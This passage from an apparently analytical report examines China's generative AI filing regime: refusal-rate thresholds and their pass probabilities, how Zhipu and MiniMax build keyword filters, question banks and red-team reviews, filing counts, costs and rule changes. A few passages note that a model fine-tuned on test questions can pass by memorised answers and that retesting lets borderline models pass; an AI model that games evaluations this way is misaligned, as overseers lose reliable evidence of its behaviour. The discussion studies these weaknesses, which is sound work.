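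A specialised model has more freedom to avoid topics. A recipe chatbot, for example, does not have to discuss history, but if it doesn't, its developer must move the history questions into the bank of questions that the model should refuse. The chatbot is then supposed to refuse them consistently.

The 90 percent pass mark is in the main text of the standard, but the sizes of the question banks and the 95 and 5 percent limits come from an appendix that the Chinese original marks as informative. The main text sets no number for refusals. It requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal or unhealthy content, and to answer all others.

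The main text also defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. This fits the demand for a test account without filters. A company whose filter catches every bad answer could still fail the 90 percent test if its model produces too many of them.

Many of the remaining requirements concern records and controls that a tester can look for. The company must keep the computers on which it trains a model separate, at least in software, from those that serve users. It must check the model for hidden backdoors. If it trains on what users type, it must let them opt out easily, for example within four clicks. A few items, such as disclosing which foundation model a service uses, are optional in the assessment. For the others, the tester marks the whole item as non-compliant if even one result is missing.

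### Why companies need a margin

A model that exactly meets the refusal standard will often fail the test. The tester draws 300 questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them, or 285. A model that refuses 95 percent of such questions in the long run will refuse 285 on average, but in some draws it will refuse fewer and fail.

If each question is an independent trial with the same chance of refusal, the binomial distribution gives the chance of passing:

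| Long-run refusal rate | Chance of refusing at least 285 of 300 questions |
|---|---|
| 94% | 28% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 96% | 85% |
| 97% | 98% |

A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing should therefore aim for about 97 percent. But a model that refuses dangerous questions more often may also refuse harmless ones more often, and it must pass a test on each kind. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and 5 percent of those it should answer. If the two results are independent, its chance of passing both tests is only 32 percent. With rates of 97 and 3 percent, the chance rises to 96 percent.

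A model needs a similar margin on the test of generated content. If exactly 90 percent of its output is acceptable, it has about a 53 percent chance of passing on a draw of 1,000 questions. At 92 percent, its chance is about 99 percent.

Retesting helps borderline models pass. A model with a long-run refusal rate of 95 percent has an 81 percent chance of passing the refusal test at least once in two attempts with fresh questions, even if the developer changes nothing between them. A model at 94 percent, which is below the standard, has a 48 percent chance. A pass after several rounds is therefore weaker evidence of a safe model than a pass on the first attempt.

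In real tests, answers to questions on the same subject tend to pass or fail together, which makes the results more variable and calls for a larger margin. A more serious problem is that the company writes its own question banks, and the standard does not require officials to use them. Officials who test the model through their accounts may ask harder or more topical questions, so a model that scores 97 percent on its developer's questions may do worse on theirs. Because the company has not seen those questions, it cannot calculate how large a margin it needs.

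### Registration or licensing?

Scholars disagree about whether this process is closer to registration or licensing. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that China's recent AI measures give the public little protection and do more to help the industry by informing and coordinating it. Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many AI companies only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence before launch. Sheehan (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by refusing to accept a filing until they were satisfied that the model was safe.

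A company that only has to register its service, so that officials know it exists, can choose its own launch date. If the company needs a licence, officials decide whether the service may operate, and the launch date depends on them.

The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise gave some support to each reading. They described algorithm filing as relatively easy and largely a formality, but model filing as much harder, with repeated tests by the authorities. Bit Wise concluded that regulators clearly see generative products before launch and can keep them offline. The interviews do not settle the question on their own, because there were few of them, they took place in the spring of 2024, and the lawyers sometimes contradicted one another.

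Later evidence mostly supports Sheehan. Under the Guangzhou guide, a service gets a filing number only if it passes both provincial and national tests. Pi and colleagues classify the system as pre-market approval, although they worked mainly from public documents and could not observe how officials check what companies submit. They also note that the in-person testing has no explicit legal basis. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down public services that have not completed filing, particularly if they have many users or produce illegal content.

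App stores also put pressure on developers to comply. Han Kun reports that a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect. The operator told developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China. A developer that depends on an app store can lose its users before any regulator contacts it.

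Model filing is in effect a licence for a company with its own public chatbot. Zhang's description fits algorithm filing well and registration fairly well. Registration is now the more common route for new services, with 224 completed in September and October 2026, compared with 133 model filings. But every registered app depends on a model that has already passed through model filing, the heavier procedure, so officials still control which models are available to build on.

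Model filing is also harder to plan for than an ordinary licence. Officials have no published deadline and have not committed to using only the published tests. A company that does not pass is told to adjust its model and try again, so it may never receive a final refusal that it could challenge.

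## How have Chinese companies built the requirements into their engineering?

Officials who test a chatbot in China can ask questions its developer has never seen, so the developer cannot prepare just by correcting answers one by one. It has to work on the training data, the model's behaviour and the software around the model, and much of that software has to keep running after launch.

Much of the company evidence comes from Zhipu and MiniMax, two developers that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and have to describe their operations and risks to investors. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. MiniMax's products include companion chatbots and a video generator. Their disclosures are good evidence that a procedure exists but weak evidence that it works.

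### Training the model

Zhipu says it reviews its data before training and cleans it several times to remove illegal content, discriminatory material and personal information. It also gives extra weight to data from "mainstream media", which in China usually means officially supervised outlets, to encourage "positive values". A developer can give data extra weight by, for example, training the model on the same newspaper articles several times but on most web pages only once.

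According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026), Chinese officials first drafted a rule requiring all sources of training data to comply with the government's information controls. Early Chinese models were trained on the wider internet, including sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, and losing that data would have set companies back by months. The final version instead applied the controls to the content a service provides to the public. A lawyer who has represented Alibaba told the newspaper that some influential technology companies had changed policies while they were still drafts.

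The national standard later restored a limit on bad data, but defined it as a share that a company measures in a sample. Engineers can automate much of this check. Developers helped draft the standard, which may explain why software can test so many of its requirements.

After the first round of training, people called annotators write or rate example answers. Zhipu says that its rules for annotators follow the core socialist values and that two levels of reviewers check their work. Zhipu then uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model to prefer answers that people rate highly. If two annotators disagree about whether a joke about an official is acceptable, the decision has to follow the written rules, and the model learns from the result.

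The company also needs questions to test the model with. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report on how many questions the regulator required. Those numbers and the size of Zhipu's keyword list are far above the minimums in the later national standard.

| What the company prepares | Minimum in the national standard | Reported in practice |
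|---|---|---|
| Sensitive keywords | 10,000 | More than 500,000 (Zhipu, 2025) |
| Questions that test for safe answers | 2,000 | 20,000 to 70,000 (2024) |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 5,000 to 10,000 (2024) |

About half of the questions that models were meant to refuse concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Companies may need fewer questions now that the standard is in force, but they may still prepare far more than the minimum because officials can go beyond the published tests.

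Developers probably use these questions for training as well as testing. Under the standard, a tester draws only 1,000 questions from the main bank, so a bank of 70,000 is much larger than the test requires. A developer could fine-tune the model on part of the bank, training it further on chosen questions and good answers, but would have to hold back the rest for testing. A model trained on the test questions may pass by repeating memorized answers and still fail when an official rephrases a question.

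Keyword lists can also miss rephrased questions. A reader's comment on the Language Log post reproduces some Fudan University test questions that the Financial Times published. One asks for ways to attack an unnamed "large Asian country" over policies that hold back free markets. It contains no obviously forbidden word, so the model itself has to recognise that the question is about China.

### The software around the model

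Zhipu reviews all content automatically and has people review selected cases. Its system includes the keyword list, other content detection and a mechanism for refusing to answer. An internal "Blue Team" attacks the system to find weaknesses, and the company then updates its keywords and security policies.

A filter can check the user's question before the model answers, or check the answer before the user sees it. Companies have reason to do both, because a harmless question can produce a bad answer, and checking questions also lets a company identify users who keep trying to get forbidden content.

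The Journal reported that operators must cut off a user who asks improper questions three times in a row or five times in a day. To apply this rule, the service has to classify every question and keep a count for every account. A filter that is slightly too sensitive could lock out many of a service's most active users. Suppose a user asks 50 harmless questions a day, and the filter wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless questions. If its errors are independent, the user has about a 0.3 percent chance of reaching five false alarms in a day. At a 5 percent error rate, the chance rises to about 10 percent.

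A provider must also keep records of the illegal output it stops and reports. The rules do not prescribe a design for the logs, but to find out why a bad answer got through, the company has to know what the user asked, which version of the model answered and what each filter decided. If it keeps these records separately, it may not be able to match them later.

The labelling rules also create work for product teams. A video generator has to add a mark to the picture and write information into the file when it creates the video. MiniMax says it puts its own watermark on some of its output.

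After launch, companies regularly update the keywords and test questions. Zhipu also says it monitors public opinion around the clock and regularly drills staff on its three-tier emergency plan.

### When the model changes

Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, GLM-4.6 in September and GLM-4.7 in December. A company that releases models this often needs a routine for deciding whether a new version changes anything in its filing, because it has ten working days to report a change. Zhipu has written procedures for updating algorithms, assessing their security and retiring old models.

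This check most likely compares the new version with what the company told the regulator. A faster version with the same functions may need only an internal test. If the company has added a new type of training data or let the chatbot operate other software, its old security assessment may no longer describe the product.

According to a notice carried by the brokerage Webull, the December 2025 draft measures on services that imitate human personality called for a security assessment when a company launched such a service, added related functions or made major changes because of new technology. They also called for one when the service passed one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Under such a rule, a companion app that suddenly became popular could need an assessment even if its model hadn't changed, so the company would have to connect its user statistics to its compliance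 work.

### Staff, costs and consultants

At Zhipu, a science and technology ethics committee reviews a model before development and again before launch. A separate committee, with members from the compliance and business sides, covers security and compliance. Each business line has a liaison to this committee. The liaisons attended training in February and August 2025 on topics such as privacy checks for mobile apps and secure data interfaces. Zhipu counted only 32 attendances at its data security and privacy training that year.

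The cost of compliance is hard to estimate. Zhipu spent 3.18 billion yuan (about 440 million US dollars) on research and development in 2025, and MiniMax spent 180 million dollars in the first nine months of that year, but neither total separates compliance from other work. Any separation would be partly arbitrary, because the same annotator can teach a model both to give clear answers and to avoid forbidden ones.

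*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Graylin found that leading Chinese developers generally treated safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own, and that they already considered the rules burdensome. If so, the standard's list of risks probably strongly influences which failures their engineers look for.

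Even companies with elaborate procedures warn that they may not satisfy the regulator. The New York Times reports that Zhipu warned investors about the burden of half a dozen or more AI-related regulations, and said it could not be sure that regulators would always find it compliant. MiniMax warned that it might not identify or restrict all prohibited output in time, and that authorities could make it restrict or discontinue features. Such warnings are not forecasts, because lawyers include many unlikely events in them. Zhipu also told investors that its products had not required any regulatory approval, presumably because it does not count a filing as an approval.

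Companies can also pay for outside help, from consultancies such as Sabio or from lawyers like those whom Bit Wise interviewed.

Such advisers are probably useful because they know things the published rules leave out. A company that has filed one model knows only how one provincial office reacted to it, but an adviser who has handled many applications can tell a client which documents an office tends to send back and what kinds of questions its testers ask. It is less clear how much time this saves, and consultancies have an interest in making the process sound difficult.

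### Do published requirements speed up releases?

In the trade publication Compliance Week, the independent researcher Collin Hogue-Spears (2026) argues that detailed rules have made Chinese companies faster. When regulators specify what information they want, a company can turn the requirements into a list of documents and test results. Engineers then produce these while they build the model. By the time they stop adding features, most of the filing is ready, and the lawyers only have to confirm it.

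According to Hogue-Spears, many US companies leave legal review until the product is otherwise ready to ship, and the lawyers may then discover that evidence is missing. Hogue-Spears recommends putting compliance staff in the product team and tracking the time between the last new feature and legal approval as a performance measure.

The argument is convincing for some kinds of evidence. A company that records the source of each document as it collects training data can easily list its sources later, but one that mixes billions of documents first may never be able to reconstruct the list. Zhipu's reviews before development and its liaisons in the business lines resemble the arrangement Hogue-Spears describes. They show how one company organises the work, but not how much time the company saves.

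Hogue-Spears's main example is weaker. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the Chinese public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect. Hogue-Spears uses this to illustrate how quickly a prepared company can launch, but acknowledges that the operating model behind the approval had been "years in the making".

The 16 days do not measure how long the review took, because Baidu had been testing Ernie Bot with a limited group of users since March 2023, more than five months before the public launch, and had seen the rules in advance. The authorities published a draft in April and issued the final text on 13 July (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023, *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*), seven weeks before the launch.

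The length of the review depends on when Baidu first gave officials its documents or access to the model, which the two public dates don't show. The review took more than four months if Baidu did so in April, but at most 16 days if it waited until the Interim Measures took effect.

Baidu also probably had no detailed published specification to work from. The national standard, with its numerical tests, took effect more than two years after Ernie Bot opened. Baidu may well have learned what officials wanted by talking to them. That would still show the value of preparation, but a smaller company without the same access could not easily do the same.

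Hogue-Spears also writes that regulators publish exact criteria and approval timelines. This is true of algorithm filing, which has a 30-working-day limit, but model filing has no known guaranteed national deadline. Hogue-Spears cites the rapid growth in the number of filed services as further evidence. That growth shows that more companies are completing the filing process, but it doesn't show how long each one waited.

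A second article, Hogue-Spears's *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026), makes the more modest claim that China's requirements are public and companies can plan for them. It also warns that retraining a model or connecting it to a new tool can take it beyond what the original filing covered. An engineering team can therefore prepare most of the evidence in advance, but still needs to schedule time for unexpected questions.

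### Choosing products that need less approval

A company can also reduce its compliance work by choosing a different product or market. These choices are easy to document, but showing that regulation caused them is harder.

Companies save the most work by building on a model that someone else has filed. According to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025), local authorities had recorded 233 applications or functions of this kind by 30 June 2025. Retraining the model would probably require a full filing, so these companies have a reason to customise their products with written instructions and a searchable database instead. A small company might avoid retraining anyway because of the cost.

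Selling to businesses can also keep a model outside the filing rules if the customer uses it only internally. The filing duty applies if the customer later opens the system to the public. Zhipu had more than 8,000 institutional customers by mid-2025 and can install its models on a customer's own computers. Businesses and public bodies accounted for 4.7 billion of the 5.3 billion yuan that customers in China spent on large language models in 2024. Graylin reports that general-purpose chatbots earn little money in China, which may explain the focus on businesses better than the filing rules do.

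The Interim Measures do not cover services offered only to people outside mainland China, so a developer can launch abroad first and learn from those users while it prepares its filing at home. MiniMax (2026) reported revenue of $79 million for 2025, more than 70 percent of it from international markets. But Graylin describes foreign demand as the main source of growth for Chinese developers generally, so MiniMax had a strong commercial reason to sell abroad regardless of the rules at home.

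Selling abroad also has legal and commercial risks. In December 2024, Apple removed a version of MiniMax's Talkie app from its App Store in some countries for about two months. MiniMax says Apple gave no reason. Average daily downloads fell by about 16,800, and MiniMax changed some of the app's features before the app returned. In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California over its video generator. MiniMax calculated that it might have to pay up to 75 million dollars in statutory damages, nearly as much as its revenue that year.

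Some developers publish a model's weights so that other people can download and run it, as Zhipu did with GLM-4.5 at launch. The download does not normally include the developer's keyword list or other filters, so training matters more. Anyone who uses the model to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to comply with the filing rules for that service.

Developers told Graylin that they published weights mainly for commercial reasons and that the government had not pressed them to stop. They also said Alibaba kept some models closed for business reasons. Yet in July 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Graylin suggests that the developers may not have known about the plans, officials may have disagreed among themselves, or the proposed restrictions may have been narrower than a general move to closed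 weights.

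## How many services clear China's filing, how fast and at whose cost?

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed China's model filing and 955 applications had completed the lighter registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China.

The number of model filings has grown quickly. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports 64 by December 2023 and 302 by December 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 by the end of 2025. Completed filings averaged about 20 a month in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 50 in the first ten months of 2026.

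These averages hide large swings. The total stood at 439 on 30 June 2025, according to MLex, so 137 services completed the filing in the first half of that year and 309 in the second. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records only 48 in January and February 2026, though the Lunar New Year holiday may explain some of the dip. Official totals quoted by Zhu and Lü (2026), in *企业AI备案了吗？*, for the end of April and by Sabio for the end of June make it possible to work out the rest of the year:

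| Period in 2026 | Model filings completed | Registrations completed |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | 48 | 46 |
| March–April | 72 | 49 |
| May–June | 120 | 68 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 |

Enforcement is one likely reason for the jump in registrations. Zhu and Lü, who write for the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda, report that the CAC began a nationwide campaign against abuses of AI applications in April 2026 and made missing filings and registrations an early target. They describe a company that built a filed model into its own product and assumed the model developer's filing covered it. Local officials disagreed and made the company correct this. In the campaign's first phase, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, but Zhu and Lü do not say how many of these had failed to file or register. Some of the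 recent growth may therefore come from services that were already online.

### Why a rising count does not show a shorter wait

The growing count, which Hogue-Spears cited as evidence of quick launches, shows only how many applications finish. A basic result in the study of queues, known as Little's law, shows what is missing. In a queue that is neither growing nor shrinking,

average wait = applications under review ÷ applications completed per month.

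If 200 applications are under review and 50 finish each month, the average wait is four months. If 400 are under review, the wait is eight months, but the published count of completed filings grows at the same rate. The count can also grow faster while the wait lengthens. If an office goes from finishing 20 filings a month with 60 under review to finishing 50 a month with 200 under review, the wait rises from three months to four. The CAC does not publish how many applications are under review, so nobody outside the government can calculate the actual wait this way.

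### The much larger algorithm register

Some sources also cite a figure of about 6,000 Chinese AI filings, which comes from the algorithm register, the public list of completed algorithm filings. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* calls the entries more than 6,000 "approved companies", which overstates both the number of companies and how much officials have tested.

In the most careful study of this register, Pi and colleagues read the rules, templates and guidance behind it, then analysed the public entries and compared the system with a British register of algorithms used by public bodies. The CAC published the Chinese entries in batches of Word documents with no search function, so anyone analysing them had to compile them first. Each entry gives little more than the algorithm's name and type, the company, the product and its purpose.

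Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 entities in the register as of November 2025. About 76 percent of the entities had filed only one. Tencent had filed the most (33), followed by ByteDance (23), Baidu (19), SenseTime (16) and Xiaobing (14), a company that began at Microsoft Research Asia. Together, these five filed less than 2 percent of the algorithms.

Pi and colleagues infer from the single filings that most participants are small. That is plausible, but a large bank or carmaker with one chatbot would also have a single entry. The ranking is also uncertain, because ChinaTalk counts 67 products and algorithms for Alibaba, which is not in Pi and colleagues' top five. ChinaTalk may have grouped Alibaba's subsidiaries together, while Pi and colleagues counted each legal entity separately. If so, some of the apparently small companies in the register may belong to large groups.

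The algorithm register also grows much faster than the model filing. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* reports that in April 2025 the register held 3,739 generative tools and was gaining 250 to 300 a month. The model filing gained about 15 services a month in the first three months of that year and reached 346 by 31 March, according to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025). Many services appear in both lists, so adding the totals would count them twice.

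### How long companies wait

In the spring of 2024, a Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with filings. The agency was considering requiring the thorough procedure only for high-risk models. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process for large models and reduce companies' compliance costs.

Later estimates run from two months to about half a year. *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* posed as a student start-up that had fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen model and asked for quotes from agents who sell filing help on the shopping site Taobao. The article is undated, but it counts more entries than the register held in November 2025, so it probably describes the market in late 2025 or early 2026. One agent promised to write the documents in 15 working days and expected the CAC to take about four months to review them. ChinaTalk puts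 the usual review at two to five months, but says a company that has to start again may wait up to a year. In August 2026, Sabio said only that a full filing can take "several months", particularly if officials ask for repeated tests or changes.

Beijing officials announced at a press conference on 28 February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut the city's average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By then 216 models from Beijing had completed the filing, more than a quarter of the national total, so a real improvement there would help many companies.

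It is hard to tell how much of the improvement companies would notice. The report does not specify whether the measured time starts when a company first contacts the office or when officials accept its documents. If the guidance comes before the measured time starts, the company may be doing the same work earlier. An average may also leave out the slowest cases. Suppose ten companies apply, eight finish in two months and two are still revising their models a year later. The average for completed filings is two months because it excludes the two unfinished ones.

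Waits may also differ between provinces, whose offices review applications first, so Beijing's two-month average may not apply to Guangdong, one of the largest centres after Beijing. Guangdong's total rose from eight filed services in 2023 to 195 by September 2026, nearly a fifth of the national figure, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *三年增长23倍！一图看懂广东备案大模型“加速度”* (2026).

The lighter procedures also take weeks or months. AppInChina's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?* estimates up to 40 working days (about eight weeks) for an algorithm filing, including the formal review. The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions estimates two to three months for registration and three to six for a model filing. Both companies are weak sources for these figures because neither explains how it reached them.

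### What a filing costs

Agents on Taobao quoted ChinaTalk between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for a full generative AI filing. Algorithm filings for recommendation or content moderation systems cost less. One agent offered a full refund if the CAC rejected the documents, while others offered to keep revising them. The fee covers the paperwork, including a safety assessment of more than 100 pages, but the company still has to make the model pass.

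These prices were opening offers to an invented customer and seemed negotiable. They are still among the few concrete figures available, because companies rarely report their filing costs separately.

For a small company, waiting for approval probably costs more than hiring an agent. Suppose a five-person start-up spends 100,000 yuan a month on salaries and computing and cannot earn anything until its chatbot launches. A four-month review would cost 400,000 yuan, five times the highest quote. Cutting the review to two months would save 200,000 yuan, more than any discount on the paperwork. A company that can sell to business customers in the meantime would lose less.

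The formal requirements are the same for a start-up and for Alibaba, but the cost takes up a much larger share of a start-up's budget. Zhipu spent about 80,000 yuan on research and development every 13 minutes in 2025. Large developers can also work on other products during a review, while a start-up may have only one.

Small companies can avoid much of this burden if registration is enough for their product. ChinaTalk also argues that China's many open models reduce the burden, because a newcomer can build on weights that regulators have already reviewed. But a company that runs such a model on its own servers probably still needs a full filing, and one that fine-tunes a filed model may not know which procedure applies. Zhu and Lü note that the public rules set no numerical threshold for how much fine-tuning requires a new filing. They advise companies to consider whether the weights have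 changed, whether the model's abilities have changed substantially and who controls the resulting model. A start-up may therefore have to pay for advice before it knows whether it needs the expensive procedure.

Filing takes extra work for foreign companies. Sabio lists finding a suitable Chinese entity to apply, obtaining internet licences, documenting training data collected abroad and getting help from the model's foreign developer. Some foreign companies do complete the filing. In July 2026 the CAC named Apple Intelligence among seven newly filed services that run on users' devices.

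### Local subsidies

Some local governments pay companies that complete a filing. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues, who cite a 2024 notice from the city's Nanshan district. A revised draft policy from Shenzhen's Longgang district would give companies up to 500,000 yuan for each model that passes the national filing, capped at 2 million yuan a year per company. The 500,000 yuan maximum would cover the highest Taobao quote six times.

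But few companies can count on the money. ChinaTalk found that a filing is usually necessary but not sufficient for such support. Many programmes accept only first-time filers, require a minimum model size or local incorporation, or make companies compete for a limited budget. A minimum size may exclude the start-ups that need help most. Longgang's draft would reward models that have already passed, so it would not help a company that runs out of money during the review.

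The same draft offers companies up to 20 million yuan towards computing power, which suggests that the filing award is a small part of an effort to attract AI developers. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* argues that local governments shape where AI companies cluster through this kind of fiscal competition. Subsidies also make the filing counts harder to interpret, because a company that could receive 1 million yuan for an algorithm has a reason to file it even if the product has few users.

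### The applications nobody can count

Bit Wise notes that the authorities publish successful filings but not failed ones. The public lists also leave out companies that withdrew, are still revising their models or decided not to apply. For example, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported one completed filing in September and October 2026 for a service that imitates human interaction, but that count doesn't show how many such services applied.

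In a May 2024 estimate, the Chinese technology news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China and found that about 45 percent had completed the filing. This is not a pass rate, because the remaining models had not necessarily been rejected. According to Bit Wise, academic research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to offer them to the public. Other developers may have planned only internal uses or may still have been waiting for a decision.

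36Kr compared successful filings with all known models, not with applications, so its figure isn't a pass rate. Its estimate implies about 137 filed models. That is consistent with a pass rate of 91 percent by then, if 150 developers had applied. It is also consistent with 56 percent, if the developers of all the models except the 60 academic ones had applied.

Even a true pass rate would reveal little, because companies can keep trying until they pass. The share that pass on the first attempt and the time from first contact to approval would be more useful to a company planning a launch. On 9 November 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China replaced the old algorithm filing website with a single system for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filings. The agency promised to make filing and looking up entries easier, but did not commit to publishing refusals or processing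 times.

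## How stable have China's rules been?

China's written AI rules have been much more stable than the procedure for filing under them. Companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public still file under a system that the first AI rule created, and they have usually seen a draft of each new rule months before it took effect. Many parts of the filing procedure have changed since 2022, including the website, which the CAC replaced in November 2026. Enforcement comes in bursts. Policy on who may buy a Chinese AI company, and on what technology it may send abroad, has been the least stable.

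### The filing rules

The deep synthesis provisions repeated the filing and assessment duties of the recommendation-algorithm rule almost unchanged, as Bit Wise shows by comparing the articles. The Interim Measures of 2023 then referred to the recommendation-algorithm rule by name. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the newest rules, on AI services that imitate human personality, also add to the three earlier rules without replacing any. It advises companies that already have an algorithm filing to check whether it needs updating.

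This makes compliance work last longer. A company that set up a team and a database in 2022 to keep its filings current has had a use for both ever since, so a new rule puts less of its spending at risk. Hogue-Spears sees this as a general habit: "Beijing extends instruments rather than replacing them". For example, China added an AI clause to its Cybersecurity Law instead of passing a separate AI law. Hogue-Spears reasonably expects officials to add any future test for dangerous hacking abilities to the existing filing.

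Companies have also had some notice of each rule. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) gives the dates for the first two rules, and Digital Policy Alert records when the humanlike AI rules went out for comment and when the CAC adopted them.

| Rule | Draft | Final text | In force | Days from final text to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 60 |
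| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 46 |
| Generative AI (Interim Measures) | April 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 33 |
| Humanlike AI services | 27 December 2025 | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 96 |

For the first two rules, the final date is the day officials signed the text, which companies may have seen a little later. Companies had longer to prepare for the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, about six months.

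These periods are short compared with the two years companies had to prepare for the GDPR. A developer could not do much retraining in the 33 days before the Interim Measures took effect, so in practice it had to start preparing based on the draft.

### What a draft is worth

The April 2023 draft would have been a poor guide for engineers. By July the authorities had relaxed its requirements for training data and output, exempted research and internal use, and dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content.

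A developer that took the April draft literally might have thrown out most of its web data, then learned in July that it could have kept it. The draft never had legal force, so its revision is not evidence that the rules were unstable. But it shows that companies can learn from a draft that a rule is coming without learning what the rule will require. The sensible response was probably to prepare for the requirements that were unlikely to change, such as the security assessment, and wait on the rest.

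Companies had some part in the revision. Sheehan found that China's AI rules come more from years of debate among mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies than from top leaders' orders. But the lawyer who told The New York Times that influential companies had changed policies at the draft stage did not say which company obtained which change. Officials also had their own reasons to relax the draft. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, told the newspaper that regulators have to consider whether enforcement could undermine "entrepreneurship and business vitality".

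Large companies that help shape a rule learn about it earlier than everyone else. Alibaba may find out when an official first asks for its opinion, while a five-person start-up finds out when the CAC publishes the draft.

### The procedure behind the rules

The model filing is much less stable than the articles that require it. In the summer of 2023, the authorities relied on a security assessment for new technologies, introduced in 2018, that also involved the police. Bit Wise describes this arrangement as temporary. Within months, the CAC replaced it with the model filing and became the only agency in charge.

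Chinese lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed in the spring of 2024 said the new procedure was poorly formalised and constantly changing. One company's experience might not apply to another company, or even to its own next application three months later. The lawyers disagreed even about who started the process. Some thought the company had to apply, while others thought it should complete an algorithm filing and wait for the CAC to ask for more. Officials had also reportedly applied the procedure to some products meant only for business customers.

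None of this required a change in the law, so a company that read only the Interim Measures could have missed that the process was different.

The procedure is probably more settled now. Guangdong has published a sequence of steps, and the national standard gives numbers for some things companies previously had to guess. Several later changes have made the process easier for companies, including lighter registration for applications built on a filed model. The interviews took place more than two years ago, when the model filing was less than a year old, so they are better evidence of how the system began than of how it works today. The timing and the officials' questions are still hard to predict, though.

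### Rules for companion chatbots

The rules on humanlike AI services are the best recent test of stability, because the CAC took them from draft to enforcement in under seven months. The December 2025 draft responded to fears that people, especially children, were becoming dependent on chatbots. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, over a fifth of whom said they would talk to AI but not to other people. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft caused heated discussion among Chinese AI developers.

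Parts of the draft survived almost unchanged. The final rules require a security assessment at the same numbers of users as the draft (listed in Mayer Brown, 2026), and both versions require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. A company that began work on these requirements in January would still have been able to use that work under the final rules.

Other parts changed, and in both directions:

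- **Scope.** The draft covered services that simulate a human personality for emotional interaction. The final text covers only *ongoing* emotional interaction and expressly excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research.
- **Children.** Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reports that the draft allowed emotional companionship for minors if a guardian consented. The final rules ban virtual partners and virtual family members for all minors, whatever their parents think. Other humanlike services need a guardian's consent only for children under 14.
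- **Training on chats.** The draft required separate consent before a company could train on users' interaction data. In the final text, this applies only to sensitive personal information in that data.

The final rules also require training data to comply with the "socialist core values". Officials had dropped a similar requirement from the generative AI draft in 2023, but it came back three years later for companion services. This suggests that companies can't count on concessions made during drafting to last.

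Companies had 96 days between the rules' final text and their start date, and some of the largest used that time to withdraw products. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao app told users on 3 July that its custom agents would go offline on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Alibaba's Qwen announced a similar withdrawal the next day, with some agents disappearing within a week. Tencent had removed a comparable feature from its Yuanbao app in June. Users protested at losing their chat histories.

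These features let people build tutors and assistants as well as companions, so the companies withdrew more than the rules seem to cover. Perhaps they could not reliably tell a history tutor from a virtual boyfriend when users wrote the instructions for both. Doubao cited only "product function adjustments", but if the rules were the main reason, three months' notice of a fairly narrow rule was not enough for even companies with very large engineering teams to feel safe keeping the features. The maximum fine of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) can hardly have worried them, but an order to suspend the service might have.

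These recent rules remain in force. In March 2026, several ministries also jointly issued measures requiring ethics committees and reviews for AI work that may pose ethical risks. Officials rarely withdraw rules, so each addition can increase a company's workload.

### Enforcement campaigns

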